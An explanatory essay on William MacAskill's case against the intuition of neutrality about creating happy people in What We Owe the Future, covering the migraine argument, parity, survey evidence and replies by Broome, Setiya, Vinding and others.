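# William MacAskill's argument against the intuition of neutrality in What We Owe the Future

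## Neutrality about creating people, and why the book opposes it

The intuition of neutrality is the view that adding a happy person to the world, while leaving everyone else as well off as before, does not in itself make the world better or worse. It is a position in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who is born, how many people there are and how well they live. In chapter 8 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill argues that the intuition is false and that good lives add value to the world. Written for general readers, the book defends longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the key moral priorities of our time.

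Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, represents such worlds as lists of numbers, one for each person's lifetime wellbeing. Suppose the first world contains two people, at levels 2 and 3, and the second contains the same two people at the same levels plus a third person at level 4. The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing, which rises from 5 to 9, so the second world is better on that view. Someone who accepts neutrality agrees about the sum but denies that adding the third person makes the world better.

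The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up this view in a 1973 article: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". In *Should We Value Population?*, the Oxford philosopher John Broome (2005) quotes the line and restates it as the claim that a world with an extra person in it is "neither better nor worse than a world that does not contain her", provided the two are the same in other respects. If adding a person is neutral, then so is "subtracting" one, by which Broome means not creating somebody who would otherwise have existed, rather than killing someone.

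Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, complains that MacAskill dismisses neutrality quickly and does nothing to motivate it. Broome does more to motivate the view, though he ends up rejecting it. When a government makes its roads safer, some of the people it saves go on to have children, who have children in turn. The total wellbeing of these descendants will generally be far greater than that of the people saved. Yet economists who put a value on road safety leave the descendants out, and hardly anyone thinks this is a mistake. Broome's explanation is that we care about the people there are and want their lives to go better, but have no natural interest in there being more people. Scarce resources do not explain the omission, because people who stay alive also use up resources every year, and nobody infers that the health service should save fewer of them.

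Broome shares the intuition. *The Welfare Economics of Population* (1996) examined whether three theories from welfare economics could accommodate it. Nine years later, he concluded, with open regret, that it must be rejected.

### No duty, no added value, equal value

People who say there is nothing wrong with staying childless can mean different things, and MacAskill's arguments apply to only some of them.

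They may mean that nobody has a duty to create a happy person. Broome describes a couple who know that any child of theirs would have a good life, but who decide that their own lives will go better without one. Few people would think they act wrongly. Most of us would go further, he suggests, and say that the couple have no positive reason to have the child, so their own interests have nothing to outweigh. This claim is about what people ought to do, which was Narveson's original subject. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) criticized the inference that someone ought to be born because he would be happy if born.

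Whether a happy person's existence makes the world better is a separate question, about value. Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger makes the world better, though most people think the donor had no duty to do it. Similarly, one can hold that happy lives make the world better and that nobody has to create them. Narveson, who coined the slogan, now appears to hold roughly this view. In *Population and Having Children Now*, he denies any general obligation to promote happiness by having children. But when he asks whether the happiness of a future child is a good reason to have it, he answers "of course!", and he adds that "the existence of people leading good lives is (normally) a good thing". He still rejects the idea that the child receives a benefit, because before it exists there is nobody to receive one. He therefore sounds closer to MacAskill on the question of value than his slogan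 suggests, but it is hard to tell how close. When he explains why good lives should matter to the rest of us, he points to the feelings of parents and other benevolent people and to the benefits that people bring one another, but the extra person in the two-world comparison brings nobody else any benefit.

Broome treats neutrality as a claim about value throughout, but he concedes that the common intuition may be about duty. If it is, his argument does not refute it. Likewise, a reader could accept every argument in MacAskill's chapter 8 about the value of happy lives and still believe that the childless couple did nothing wrong.

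Another possible meaning is that creating the happy person is exactly as good as not creating her, which is a stronger claim than neutrality. If two things are equally good, any improvement to one makes it better than the other. If one is merely neither better nor worse than the other, a small improvement need not make it better. Someone torn between a career in law and a career in music may think neither is better, and may still think so after the law firm adds a hundred pounds to its offer. If the careers had been exactly equal, the extra hundred pounds would have made the law career better.

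The two ideas are easy to confuse, even in reference works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes neutrality as the claim that an added life leaves one future "exactly as good as the other", and reports that Broome showed this to be clearly false. He did show this, but he regarded equal goodness as only one way of understanding neutrality, and a poor one. His argument against this reading relies on transitivity, the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The same rule holds for "equally good". MacAskill's central argument in the chapter also relies on transitivity, so its force depends largely on whether a defender of neutrality has to accept the "equally good" reading.

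### The Asymmetry

Almost nobody is neutral about creating people whose lives would be miserable. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, named the resulting combination of attitudes "the Asymmetry". On this view, there is a strong moral reason not to create a person whose life would be worse than no life at all, but the fact that a life would be worth living provides "no (or only a relatively weak) moral reason" to create it. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, also defends a version about reasons. MacAskill's question is about value. In those terms, the Asymmetry is the view that creating a miserable life makes the world worse, while creating a happy life does not make it better.

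Neutrality combines the Asymmetry's claim that adding a happy life does not make the world better with the claim that it does not make the world worse either. Broome accounts for both halves of the Asymmetry using a neutral range, a band of wellbeing levels within which adding a person is neutral. Adding a person below the band makes the world worse. Steele points out that the band yields both neutrality and the Asymmetry if it has no upper limit and starts at zero, the level of a life neither good nor bad for the person living it. Adding a life at −3 then makes the world worse, while adding one at 1 or 100 is neutral. Broome allows that some people would put a ceiling on the band. If the ceiling were 50, adding a life at 100 would improve the world, so anyone who accepts such a ceiling gives up the Asymmetry for lives above it.

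If happy lives make the world better, neutrality and the Asymmetry are both false. But refuting neutrality would not by itself show that happy lives make the world better, because they might make it worse. The philosopher David Benatar also rejects neutrality, but he holds that it is always better for a person not to exist, given the harms that every life contains. MacAskill therefore has to argue for the value of good lives as well as against neutrality.

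### Why most policies change who exists

Which person is born depends on which egg meets which sperm. Neither cell lives long, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if conception were delayed by a split second, a different sperm would very probably fertilise the egg, producing a different child. Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is the founding work of modern population ethics, asked how many of us could truly claim that we would still have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. MacAskill also observes, on page 173 of his book, how easily different people could have been born.

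A large policy changes, if only slightly, when people come home from work, where they live and whom they meet, and so changes the timing of many conceptions. Different children are born as a result, and they grow up to meet and marry different people. McMahan writes that after several generations, probably nobody alive would have existed without the policy.

Suppose a government can either cut carbon emissions or let them rise. If it cuts them, the people alive in two hundred years will include Bob, who has a very good life. If it lets them rise, Bob will never exist. Angela will exist instead, in a hotter and poorer world, and her life will be worth living but much worse than Bob's would have been. Most people think that letting emissions rise leads to the worse outcome. But that outcome is not worse for Angela, who would not otherwise have existed, or for Bob, who never exists. The same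 holds for everyone else alive at that date. This is called the non-identity problem. Many choices change who will exist, so a worse outcome may be worse for nobody in particular.

The case is a problem because many people find it obvious that, in Parfit's words, "what is bad must be bad for someone". Philosophers call views built on this principle person-affecting. The principle is also the most natural explanation of neutrality, since leaving a happy person uncreated is bad for no one. Combined with the fragility of identity, however, it implies that the effects of rising emissions on distant generations do not make the outcome worse. Thomas Schwartz accepted a similar implication, arguing that we have no obligation to avoid lowering the quality of life in the further future. McMahan was not persuaded, since Schwartz's only support for his premise was that he could not see how an obligation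 could fail to be owed to someone in particular. Narveson tried to fix the problem by proposing that people may decide for themselves whether to add to the population, but that if they can choose which child to produce, they should produce the happier one. McMahan replied that this rule abandons the person-affecting view, because it requires people to prefer the happier child even though the choice is better for no one.

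Wolfendale (2022), in *practical reasoning*, reads MacAskill as using the fragility of identity against neutrality itself. On this reading, if the people who would live under each policy are all merely possible additions, neutrality makes every long-term policy equally worthwhile. Wolfendale replies that we can have obligations to those who come after us, whoever they turn out to be. A landlord can owe the next tenant a working boiler before anyone has signed the lease. This seems a good answer about duties, and it is compatible with neutrality, because if no tenant ever comes, the landlord has failed nobody. But it does less to explain why Bob's world is better than Angela's. To explain that, a defender of neutrality needs some way of comparing populations that have no members in common. Broome's formulation allows such comparisons, because it covers only the addition of a person to a world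 that otherwise stays the same, whereas the choice between Angela and Bob is a swap. Steele describes a mixed view of this kind, which is neutral about additions but guided by total wellbeing when two populations are the same size. The fragility of identity therefore weakens neutrality itself less than it weakens the usual reason for believing in it, which it seriously damages.

### What is at stake for the book

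MacAskill writes that population ethics matters to longtermism because "it greatly affects how we should evaluate the end of civilisation" (p. 168, quoted in Schliesser 2023, *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*). If everyone died next year, it would be terrible for them and would end art and science. But if neutrality is true, the absence of all the generations who would have followed is not in itself a moral loss. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025) sets out a position of this kind, on which human extinction, other things equal, makes things neither better nor worse, and the important thing is to do the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist.

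MacAskill accepts that people who believe in neutrality could still care a great deal about the distant future. They would have reason to make the future good for as long as civilisation lasts, but less reason to prolong it. Schliesser doubts that the value of survival has to rest on population ethics, since someone might want civilisation to continue for the sake of the arts and sciences, or of leisure. These reasons are real, but they would hardly explain the loss that concerns MacAskill, which is the loss of the lives themselves.

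Giving up neutrality also creates a problem. Broome estimated that global warming would kill hundreds of thousands of people a year for longer than anyone can foresee. It will also change how many people are ever born, though he declined to guess whether that number will rise or fall. We can ignore that second effect only if we accept neutrality. If we reject neutrality, he wrote, the change in population might outweigh all the killing, and we could not be confident that global warming is bad.

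Vinding's *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* takes the quoted part of its title from the chapter itself. MacAskill begins his case in that chapter with a direct appeal to the lives of happy children, then discusses the fragility of identity. On pages 176 and 177, he uses the example of a child with migraines to argue that neutrality leads to a contradiction. In the rest of the chapter, he considers theories that might replace neutrality, including the total view, and how to act while uncertain which is right.

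## The direct appeal to happy and unhappy lives

MacAskill starts by imagining some happy children who stay happy as they grow up, so that each has "a rewarding life, full of love and accomplishment" (p. 172). He asks whether their existence makes the world "at least a little better", setting aside whatever they do for other people, and finds it quite intuitive that it does. Excluding their effects on others matters because believers in neutrality already accept that a new child can improve the world by delighting its grandparents or growing up to be a good doctor.

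Magnus Vinding, who has written a book defending ethical views that give priority to reducing suffering, objects that "existence" is ambiguous here, since it can mean coming into existence or continuing to exist. The children in the example are already alive, and MacAskill asks us to imagine their happiness continuing. Most people who are neutral about creating happy people would agree that this is good, since the children have interests and hopes that an early death would thwart. Vinding concedes that continued existence may not be the most obvious reading, but he expects the ambiguity to confuse many readers. He also doubts that we can ignore effects on others when we imagine a life full of love and accomplishment, because both usually involve other people.

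We can easily fix the example by imagining a child not yet conceived and asking whether the world would be better with that child's whole life in it than without it. But this version is less persuasive, because there is no longer a particular child to be glad about.

The philosopher Kieran Setiya thinks that this difference matters. "Once someone is born, you should welcome their existence as a good thing", he writes in a review that City Journal quotes, but it does not follow that you should have seen their birth as an improvement beforehand. Gladness about people who already exist seems a poor guide to such comparisons. A father may be glad that he has this son, rather than the healthier child he would have had by waiting a year, without believing that waiting would have been worse. But if "better" describes a relation between two possible worlds, which world is better should not change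 when the child is born. To remain neutral, Setiya would have to treat the welcome as a form of affection and deny that it involves judging the world better for the child's existence. That position is coherent, and the example of the happy children does not count against it.

### From miserable lives to flourishing ones

MacAskill next appeals to the belief, shared by nearly everyone, that it is bad to create a life of suffering. He asks why it should not then be good to create a flourishing life. He thinks any argument that creating the miserable life is bad would also be a good argument that creating the happy one is good.

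The simplest such argument does carry over to happy lives. If creating a miserable person is bad because their life will contain a great deal of suffering, and suffering is bad, then creating a happy person seems good because their life will contain a great deal of happiness, and happiness is good. Creating the happy person need not be as good as creating the miserable person is bad. In chapter 9, MacAskill argues that the worst possible world is much more bad than the best possible world is good.

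His challenge is also awkward for the person-affecting explanation of neutrality. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) explain why in a footnote to *Population ethical intuitions*. If what is bad must be bad for someone, and an outcome can be better or worse only for a person who exists either way, then adding a happy person is neutral, but so is adding a person whose life is torture. To avoid this, a defender of the Asymmetry can say that a bad life is worse for a person than never existing, but a good life is not better. This looks ad hoc, though the researchers note that the philosopher Jacob Nebel has shown it to be much more defensible than it first appears.

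Vinding thinks that other arguments support only one side from the start. One is that suffering is bad and worth preventing, whereas the absence of pleasure is no problem unless some existing being is deprived of it. Another comes from theories of wellbeing associated with Epicurus, according to which happiness is freedom from cravings, frustrations and other troubles. If such a theory is right, an untroubled person is already in the best possible state, and more intense pleasure would add nothing. A life can then fall short of this state but not exceed it, so it can be bad to create a miserable life, but no life is good in itself.

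In the online discussion of Vinding's essay, one commenter replied that the argument about absent pleasure merely restates the claim in dispute, so MacAskill could ask again why we have reason to prevent what is bad but none to bring about what is good. Vinding answered that ethics may be about solving problems, and that the absence of a happy person is not a problem for anyone. He noted that we would rush an ambulance to someone in agony, but that it would not be urgent to give happy people pills that made them even happier. He also argued that torture is a catastrophe compared with dreamless sleep, but that dreamless sleep is not a catastrophe compared with ecstasy.

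The charge of restating is slightly unfair, because Vinding derives his claim about creating lives from a general claim about suffering and pleasure. But his cases support less than he needs. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that they show that relieving suffering is more pressing than creating happiness, which is compatible with happiness being good. For example, the pills might well be worth distributing after the ambulances had done their work.

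The Epicurean theory would give him what he needs, but it would not support neutrality. Almost every life contains some pain or frustration, so if nothing in a life can count as positive, creating an ordinary happy person makes the world slightly worse, apart from any good that the person does for others. That fits the Asymmetry, which requires only that happy lives do not make the world better. It does not fit the view that a couple who have a happy child make the world neither better nor worse. Vinding's examples do refute MacAskill's claim about "any argument", since the Epicurean argument is coherent and plainly does not carry over. But a believer in neutrality who wants to use one of these examples has to accept much more than neutrality.

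MacAskill joined the discussion, puzzled that Vinding had called the comparison with miserable lives his main argument against the Asymmetry, because he argues against neutrality about good lives in three sections of the chapter. Vinding replied that the later sections show only that it is better to create a happier person than a less happy one, which a defender of the Asymmetry can accept.

Outside the book, MacAskill also argued briefly against views on which no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. In his example, you can either guarantee a trillion lives of bliss or remove a one in a trillion trillion trillion chance that somebody will have a life of suffering. Such views seem to require you to remove the tiny risk, which MacAskill thinks is wrong. Someone who gives happy lives no value would face the same result. Vinding answered that the example mixes a question about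 value with a separate puzzle about tiny probabilities. He proposed a choice without the probabilities, between preventing one lifetime of the most extreme torture and creating an astronomical number of blissful lives. He would prevent the torture. Many people who believe that happy lives are good might agree with him, because something can be good without making up for something terrible.

### What people say in surveys

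On page 173, MacAskill turns from his own intuitions to those of the public. Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total. Two of the experiments dealt directly with adding a person to the world.

In one, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral, then rated how much better or worse the world would be with one more person, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). The average rating was 5.06 when the new person had the best happiness imaginable and 3.08 when they had the worst suffering imaginable. These ratings were 1.06 points above and 0.92 points below the midpoint of 4, and the difference between those two distances was not statistically significant. This is the symmetry that MacAskill reports. The researchers found it again with 369 other participants, each of whom rated either a happy or an unhappy addition, and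 it held whether the world started out empty or with ten billion people.

These results support MacAskill's argument more than the example of the children does, because the participants were judging someone who would not otherwise exist. They also weaken any claim that neutrality is common sense. Caviola and colleagues describe an earlier study by the economist Dean Spears, who asked people about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% thought that the child's prospective happiness and suffering would both be morally relevant to the decision, while 15% thought that only the suffering would be.

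The rating scale had a flaw, however. The researchers labelled its midpoint "Equally good", but neutrality as Broome prefers to understand it does not make the two worlds equally good, so the scale had no place for it. In the second experiment, participants could also answer that the question made no sense or that they did not know, and fewer than 2% did so. But as the researchers acknowledge, someone can find the question sensible and still think that none of the available answers is right.

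Vinding objects that MacAskill picked one result from a study that mostly points the other way. In another experiment, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people, some with experiences like falling in love and the rest with experiences like being tortured. On average, they said about 76% would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. This may be partly because torture is more intense than falling in love. When the researchers made the experiences mild and told participants they were equally intense, the average fell to about 62%, and the most common answer was 51%.

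Vinding is right that these answers give suffering extra weight, and a fuller summary would have mentioned them. But they do not support the Asymmetry. If happy lives added nothing, no number of them could make up for a single tortured person, and participants should have required everyone in the world to be happy. A ratio of three to one implies that each happy life counts for something, which is all MacAskill needs for his case against neutrality.

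Another experiment is more troubling for his wider project. Participants chose between two civilisations of equally happy people, one ten times the size of the other. They preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but one billion to ten billion, even though the researchers had told them to assume no overcrowding or shortage of resources. When everyone was unhappy, their preference for the smaller civilisation grew stronger as the numbers rose. So even people who think that one more happy person improves the world may not think that billions more would improve it much further.

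### When the question changes

The answers were far less symmetrical in the researchers' pilot studies. In one, they asked 172 people to imagine a button that would create a new world containing 10 people who generally suffer and some number who are generally happy. The median participant wanted 1,000 happy people before pressing it, a ratio of 100 to 1. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* suggests that people might feel the same way about settling space to populate new worlds, but notes that studies asking about this directly would help.

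One of the study's authors described another pilot in the discussion of Vinding's essay. In it, 101 participants considered a machine that could create one new adult. Some rated creating a happy person and others rated creating an unhappy one, on a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good). Creating the happy person scored 4.4, barely above the midpoint, while creating the unhappy person scored 1.4. Of all the results, this comes closest to the Asymmetry.

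The difference may arise because the button questions are about an action. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may think it wrong to create a miserable person and good, but not required, to create a happy one. This can be only part of the explanation, because people should still rate a good deed well above 4 even if nobody has to do it. Vinding proposes instead that people can more easily judge lives without considering their effects on existing people when the question is about a wholly new world. Yet when participants in the main study added one person to an empty world, where there was nobody else to affect, their ratings were still symmetrical, at 5.64 for a happy person and 2.38 for an unhappy one.

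The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, had two experts assess the study. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, praised its design but thought that framing effects were hard to avoid in such surveys and that some of the results seemed contradictory. The researchers had asked what share of people must be happy for a world to be positive overall. According to David Reinstein's summary of the two evaluations, Bruers proposed also asking what share must be unhappy for a world to be negative overall. If participants required a clear majority of unhappy people, they might be weighing happiness and suffering equally after all, and the three-to-one ratio would be a product of the wording. Bruers has only "weak confidence" that people reject neutrality, since he expects their answers to depend on which other populations they could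 choose. The other evaluator objected to using averages to support claims about what "people believe", because an average of many conflicting opinions may not match any one person's view.

Some of the answers are hard to take as guidance. Participants compared a world of 1,000 people in the worst suffering imaginable with a world that also had another 1,000 people who were nearly as miserable. They tended to prefer the second world, apparently because the extra people raised average wellbeing. But when the researchers asked directly, participants said it is bad for such people to come into existence.

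In every version of the question about one very happy person, the average answer was above the midpoint, though only just in the machine study, so the evidence that people see some value in an extra happy life is fairly consistent. How much value they see, and how it compares with the badness of a miserable life, changes greatly with the wording. MacAskill can therefore fairly use the survey to deny that neutrality is ordinary people's default view, but his claim that their judgments are symmetrical is much less secure.

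These appeals give good reason to reconsider to someone who assumed neutrality because it sounded like common sense, but much less to a convinced defender. The defender can explain the happy children as a case of caring about people who already exist, and point out that most survey participants may be wrong, as they surely were about the extra thousand miserable people. The comparison with miserable lives is harder to dismiss, because the defender must explain why suffering counts when we create someone but happiness does not. But a defender who has an answer, even one that is hard to accept, like Vinding's, can consistently remain unpersuaded by all of these appeals.

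## The migraine argument and the objections to it

MacAskill's central argument against neutrality (pp. 176–177) concerns a couple considering having a child. The mother has a vitamin deficiency, so any child she conceives now will have migraines throughout its life. If she takes supplements first, the couple will have a different child, who will not have migraines. Wolfendale describes the couple's options as having no child, having a child with migraines now, or having a child without migraines later.

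Both children would have good lives, which matters because neutrality applies only to good lives. Hyde (2023), in *What We Owe the Future*, a review that takes the book's title, retells the argument with a life of suffering in place of the life with migraines. That version refutes nothing, because hardly anyone is neutral about creating a life of suffering. With the migraines restored, the argument runs as follows:

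1. Having the child with migraines is exactly as good as having no child.
2. Having the child without migraines is exactly as good as having no child.
3. If two outcomes are each exactly as good as a third, they are exactly as good as each other.
4. So the two births are equally good.
5. But having the child without migraines is better.

The last two statements cannot both be true, and MacAskill calls the result a "contradiction" (p. 177, quoted by Hyde). Few people would deny that it is better to have the child without migraines, and "exactly as good as" seems transitive. MacAskill therefore attributes the contradiction to neutrality, which is supposed to imply the first two statements.

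### Broome's version

Hyde reports that MacAskill credits the argument, in an endnote, to Broome's 2004 book *Weighing Lives*. Broome published a shorter version a year later. In it, world A contains four people. Worlds B and C contain the same four people, just as well off as in A, plus a fifth person who has a better life in B than in C. Suppose her wellbeing is 6 in B and 4 in C, and both levels fall within the neutral range. If adding her at either level is exactly as good as not adding her, then B and C are each exactly as good as A, and therefore as good as each other. But B is better than C, because it is better for her and no worse for anyone else.

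MacAskill's version is easier to resist than Broome's because his two children are different people, whereas Broome adds the same person in both worlds. Someone who thinks an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody can deny that it is better to have the child without migraines, since the child with migraines would otherwise never have existed. This reply has the same unwelcome implications as in the case of Bob and Angela. It does not work against Broome, because B is better for a particular person. MacAskill could have avoided the problem by having the mother discover her deficiency during pregnancy, when supplements would spare the same child its migraines.

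Broome concludes that if "neutral" means "equally good", there can be "at most one neutral level" of wellbeing. Philosophers call this a critical level. Adding a life above it makes the world better, and adding one below it makes the world worse. Broome allows that the level might depend on how many other people there are and how well off they are. But people who feel neutral about adding a person feel this way about a wide range of lives, so a single level cannot capture their view.

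### Whether the healthy child adds value

If the argument works, at most one of the two births can be exactly as good as having no child. This leaves open which one, if either. The child with migraines might leave the value of the world unchanged while the healthy child improves it. Or the healthy child might leave it unchanged while the child with migraines makes it slightly worse, or both might make it worse.

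Vinding had this gap in mind when he objected that the chapter's later sections support only a relative claim. He wrote that one can agree it is better to have the child without migraines than the child with them, and still think it would be better to have neither. He is right that the relative claim does not refute the Asymmetry, but he underestimates that claim, because it is enough to refute neutrality on the "equally good" reading.

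To show that having the healthy child makes the world better, MacAskill also needs the premise that having the child with migraines is at least as good as having no child. Having the healthy child is better than having the child with migraines, so it would then also be better than having no child. Most people would probably grant this premise, because migraines rarely stop a life from being good overall, but someone who accepts the Epicurean theory of wellbeing would not.

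The blogger Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* of *What We Owe the Future*, retells MacAskill's argument in a form that would supply this premise. He imagines a medical condition so terrible that it would be wrong to have a child with it, then makes the condition gradually milder until having the child is exactly neutral. He argues that there is such a point because we do not object to every inherited condition. For example, he carries a gene for baldness and does not think it would be wrong for him to have children. But having a healthy child is better than having a child with even a mild condition, which is why a pregnant woman with a vitamin deficiency should correct it. If having the child with the mild condition is exactly neutral, having the healthy child must be good.

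This version assumes that as the condition becomes milder, there is a point at which having the child is exactly as good as not having it. Someone who believes in a neutral range would deny this. They would say that once the condition is mild enough, the child's life falls within a range where having the child is neither better nor worse than not having it, but also never exactly as good. The baldness example does not help, because it is about whether having the child is wrong, and something can be bad without being wrong.

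Alexander finds none of this convincing. He worries that if creating happy people is good, he will eventually have to prefer an enormous population of barely happy people to a smaller and much happier one. He would rather say that creating happy people is not praiseworthy, a position he finds only slightly awkward.

### Setiya's objection

Setiya (2022), in *The New Moral Mathematics*, objects to the first two statements of the migraine argument. He argues that neutrality means that staying childless and having a child whose life goes well enough are on a par, which does not make them equally good. He compares this to choosing between being a philosopher and a poet. Neither is better than the other, but it does not follow that being a philosopher is equally good whatever the pay. Wolfendale makes the same point in *The Weight of Forever*, writing that we do not usually infer that an unemployed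 philosopher is exactly as well placed as an employed one.

The philosopher Ruth Chang developed the idea of parity. Two things are on a par if neither is better than the other and they are not exactly equal, as with the careers in law and music. Unlike exact equality, parity is not transitive. A well-paid philosophy job may be on a par with being a poet, and being a poet may be on a par with a badly paid philosophy job, yet the well-paid philosophy job is clearly better than the badly paid one. The migraine case can have the same structure, so there is no contradiction in saying that each birth is on a par with having no child and that the healthy birth is better than the other.

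Setiya can accept this and still hold that "better than" is transitive. In the comments on *Puzzles for Everyone*, an online essay that answers his review, a reader objected that his view violates transitivity. The essay's author, who thinks that happy lives have value, defended Setiya by replying that parity was never meant to be transitive.

Parity also blocks the further step to the conclusion that having the healthy child is better than having no child. Even if having the child with migraines is not worse than having no child, the two may be on a par. In that case, having the healthy child can be better than having the child with migraines and still be on a par with having no child.

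Broome agrees that the argument fails against this kind of neutrality. In *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, he gives Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student choosing between caring for his mother and leaving to fight for France. Plausibly, neither choice is better, yet they are not equally good. If adding a person is like this, Broome says, we can hold that B and C are each neither better nor worse than A, and that B is better than C. He rejects this form of neutrality with a separate argument, that neutral additions would cancel out real losses to other people.

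The migraine argument therefore also needs completeness, the premise that for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are exactly equal. Hyde says Broome assumes completeness in *Weighing Lives*. But according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Broome considered three accounts of the neutral range and rejected one of them, "equally good". Either way, MacAskill cannot take completeness for granted, because Setiya denies it.

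Setiya's reply defeats the argument as MacAskill presents it, but parity is an imperfect model of neutrality. The philosopher and the poet are hard to compare because each career has something the other lacks. But when we add a happy person to the world and leave everyone else exactly as well off, the larger world contains a good life that the smaller one does not, and it is hard to say what advantage the smaller world has. A small pay rise may not settle a choice between careers, but an enormous one might. If having a child is similarly on a par with staying childless, we should expect a wonderful enough life to make the world better. A defender who wants neutrality to cover every happy life, however good, would do better to say that the two worlds are incomparable, meaning that no value comparison holds between them.

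### Wolfendale's conditional obligation

Peter Wolfendale thinks MacAskill went wrong earlier, when he described the couple's decision as ranking outcomes. In his view, the couple may choose whether to have a child, but if they have one, they ought to conceive it in a way that avoids the migraines. He notes that Johann Frick developed this approach in detail in a 2020 paper. Promises work in a similar way. You ought to keep a promise you make, but this gives you no reason to make promises.

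A conditional obligation explains why the couple should wait before conceiving and why they need not have a child at all. It seems right as an account of their duties, and MacAskill could accept it, since he denies claiming that "we are morally required to bring more happy people into existence" (p. 169, quoted by Wolfendale). His argument is about which outcomes are better. For the conditional obligation to be an objection, Wolfendale would have to show that our preference for the healthy birth is only a judgment about what the couple ought to do.

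This seems doubtful. Imagine a couple who know nothing about vitamins, where whether the mother has enough of the right one when she conceives depends on which vegetables the shops happened to have. No one would break an obligation in either case, but it still seems better if she has enough and the child does not have migraines. If so, that ranking of outcomes needs explaining, and someone who is neutral about outcomes also needs an answer like Setiya's.

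### Rankings that depend on the options

One of Alexander's readers, who writes as Blacktrance, proposed another way to avoid the contradiction. On this proposal, having no child is exactly as good as the best available option of creating a child whose life is not bad, and better than creating a child whose life is bad. If the couple cannot correct the deficiency, having the child with migraines is as good as having no child. If they can, having the healthy child is as good as having no child, and having the child with migraines is worse. The contradiction does not arise because the two births are never both equal to having no child in the same comparison.

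Philosophers call this option-set dependence, the view that how two outcomes compare can depend on which other outcomes are available. Blacktrance gave the example of choosing between a moderately interesting museum and a game of Civilization that you will lose. Neither seems better, so you might treat them as equal. If you could also win the game, winning would be better than losing but still not clearly better than the museum. Alexander replied that if losing were exactly as good as the museum, winning would have to be better than the museum, and that we fail to notice only because we are bad at estimating such small differences. Parity explains the example better than either of them does. Winning and losing can both be on a par with the museum, so the comparison need not change with the options.

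Roberts defends a more developed view of this kind, on which adding people is neutral only if certain restrictions hold, such as that no other outcome is better for the people added. She regards Broome's argument as proof that neutrality needs some restriction like this. In Broome's case, adding the fifth person in C is not neutral, because that person would have been better off in B. So B can be exactly as good as A while C is worse than both. But as stated, the restriction does not help with MacAskill's version. The child with migraines exists in only one outcome, so no other outcome is better for that child, and both births still count as neutral. A defender would have to extend the restriction to cases where a happier child could have existed instead.

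Option-set dependence is plausible as a view about what people ought to do. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, an online discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025), Lukas Gloor compared a struggling family with a millionaire. The family does nothing wrong by raising a child in hardship, provided they expect its life to be worth living. The millionaire who raises a child in the same hardship acts badly, because he could easily have given it more. The child's life may be the same in both cases, but the parents had different options.

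It is harder to see why the value of the outcome should differ too. Andreas Mogensen, an Oxford philosopher who took part in the same discussion, pointed out that we can compare outcomes that nobody can bring about. Those outcomes are not anyone's options, so their ranking cannot depend on a set of options. And if an extra happy person makes the world better when nobody caused that person to exist, it is hard to see why the same should not be true when somebody did. MacAskill, who also took part, said he had not heard this argument before. Mogensen thought Broome had probably given a version of it in *Weighing Lives*.

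Michael St Jules, another participant, replied that he might apply the same rules to any set of outcomes being compared, whether or not anyone was choosing between them. He would also deny that an extra happy person improves the world when nobody is responsible for their existence. This is consistent, but it means we cannot say whether one world is better than another without first specifying which other worlds we are comparing them with, even if no one could bring any of them about.

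### An argument without exact equality

In the same discussion, Mogensen offered an argument that parity does not block. He thought he owed it to the philosopher Teru Thomas, who may have got it from Tomi Francis. It compares four outcomes involving up to four people, where # means that the person never exists:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Outcome D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
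| Person 2 | −2 | # | 2 | −2 |
| Person 3 | # | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Person 4 | # | 2 | # | # |

B seems clearly better than A, because in A someone has a life that is not worth living, while in B that person never exists and two people with good lives exist instead. Someone who is neutral about happy lives but thinks it bad to create miserable ones should find this especially easy to accept.

B and C seem equally good, because each contains three people, at levels 5, 2 and 2. C and D contain the same three people and have the same total wellbeing, 9. Mogensen mistakenly says that D is better because its total is higher, but his argument still works if D is only at least as good as C, which a utilitarian would accept. D is therefore at least as good as B, so if B is better than A, D is too.

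But D differs from A only in having an extra happy person at level 6, so neutrality implies that D is not better than A. A defender of neutrality who accepts the other comparisons must therefore deny that B is better than A, which Mogensen finds absurd.

This argument uses only the claim that neutral additions do not make the world better, so it applies whether they are equally good, on a par or incomparable. Unlike the migraine case, it also lets MacAskill conclude that adding the person at level 6 makes the world better, if B is better than A and the other steps hold. It does not show that adding every happy life makes the world better, because a critical level of 3 is compatible with all of these comparisons and implies that adding a person at level 2 would make the world worse.

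A defender could deny that B and C are equally good. Because B and C contain different people, they might be on a par or incomparable even though their numbers match. This reply is difficult for anyone who agrees with MacAskill about the migraines. Suppose we raise person 2 in C from 2 to 2.1. C now has a slightly happier person in place of a less happy one in B, just as the healthy child takes the place of the child with migraines, so C should be better than B. If we also raise person 3 in D from 6 to 7, D's total is 10 and C's is 9.1, and the argument works without assuming that B and C are equally good.

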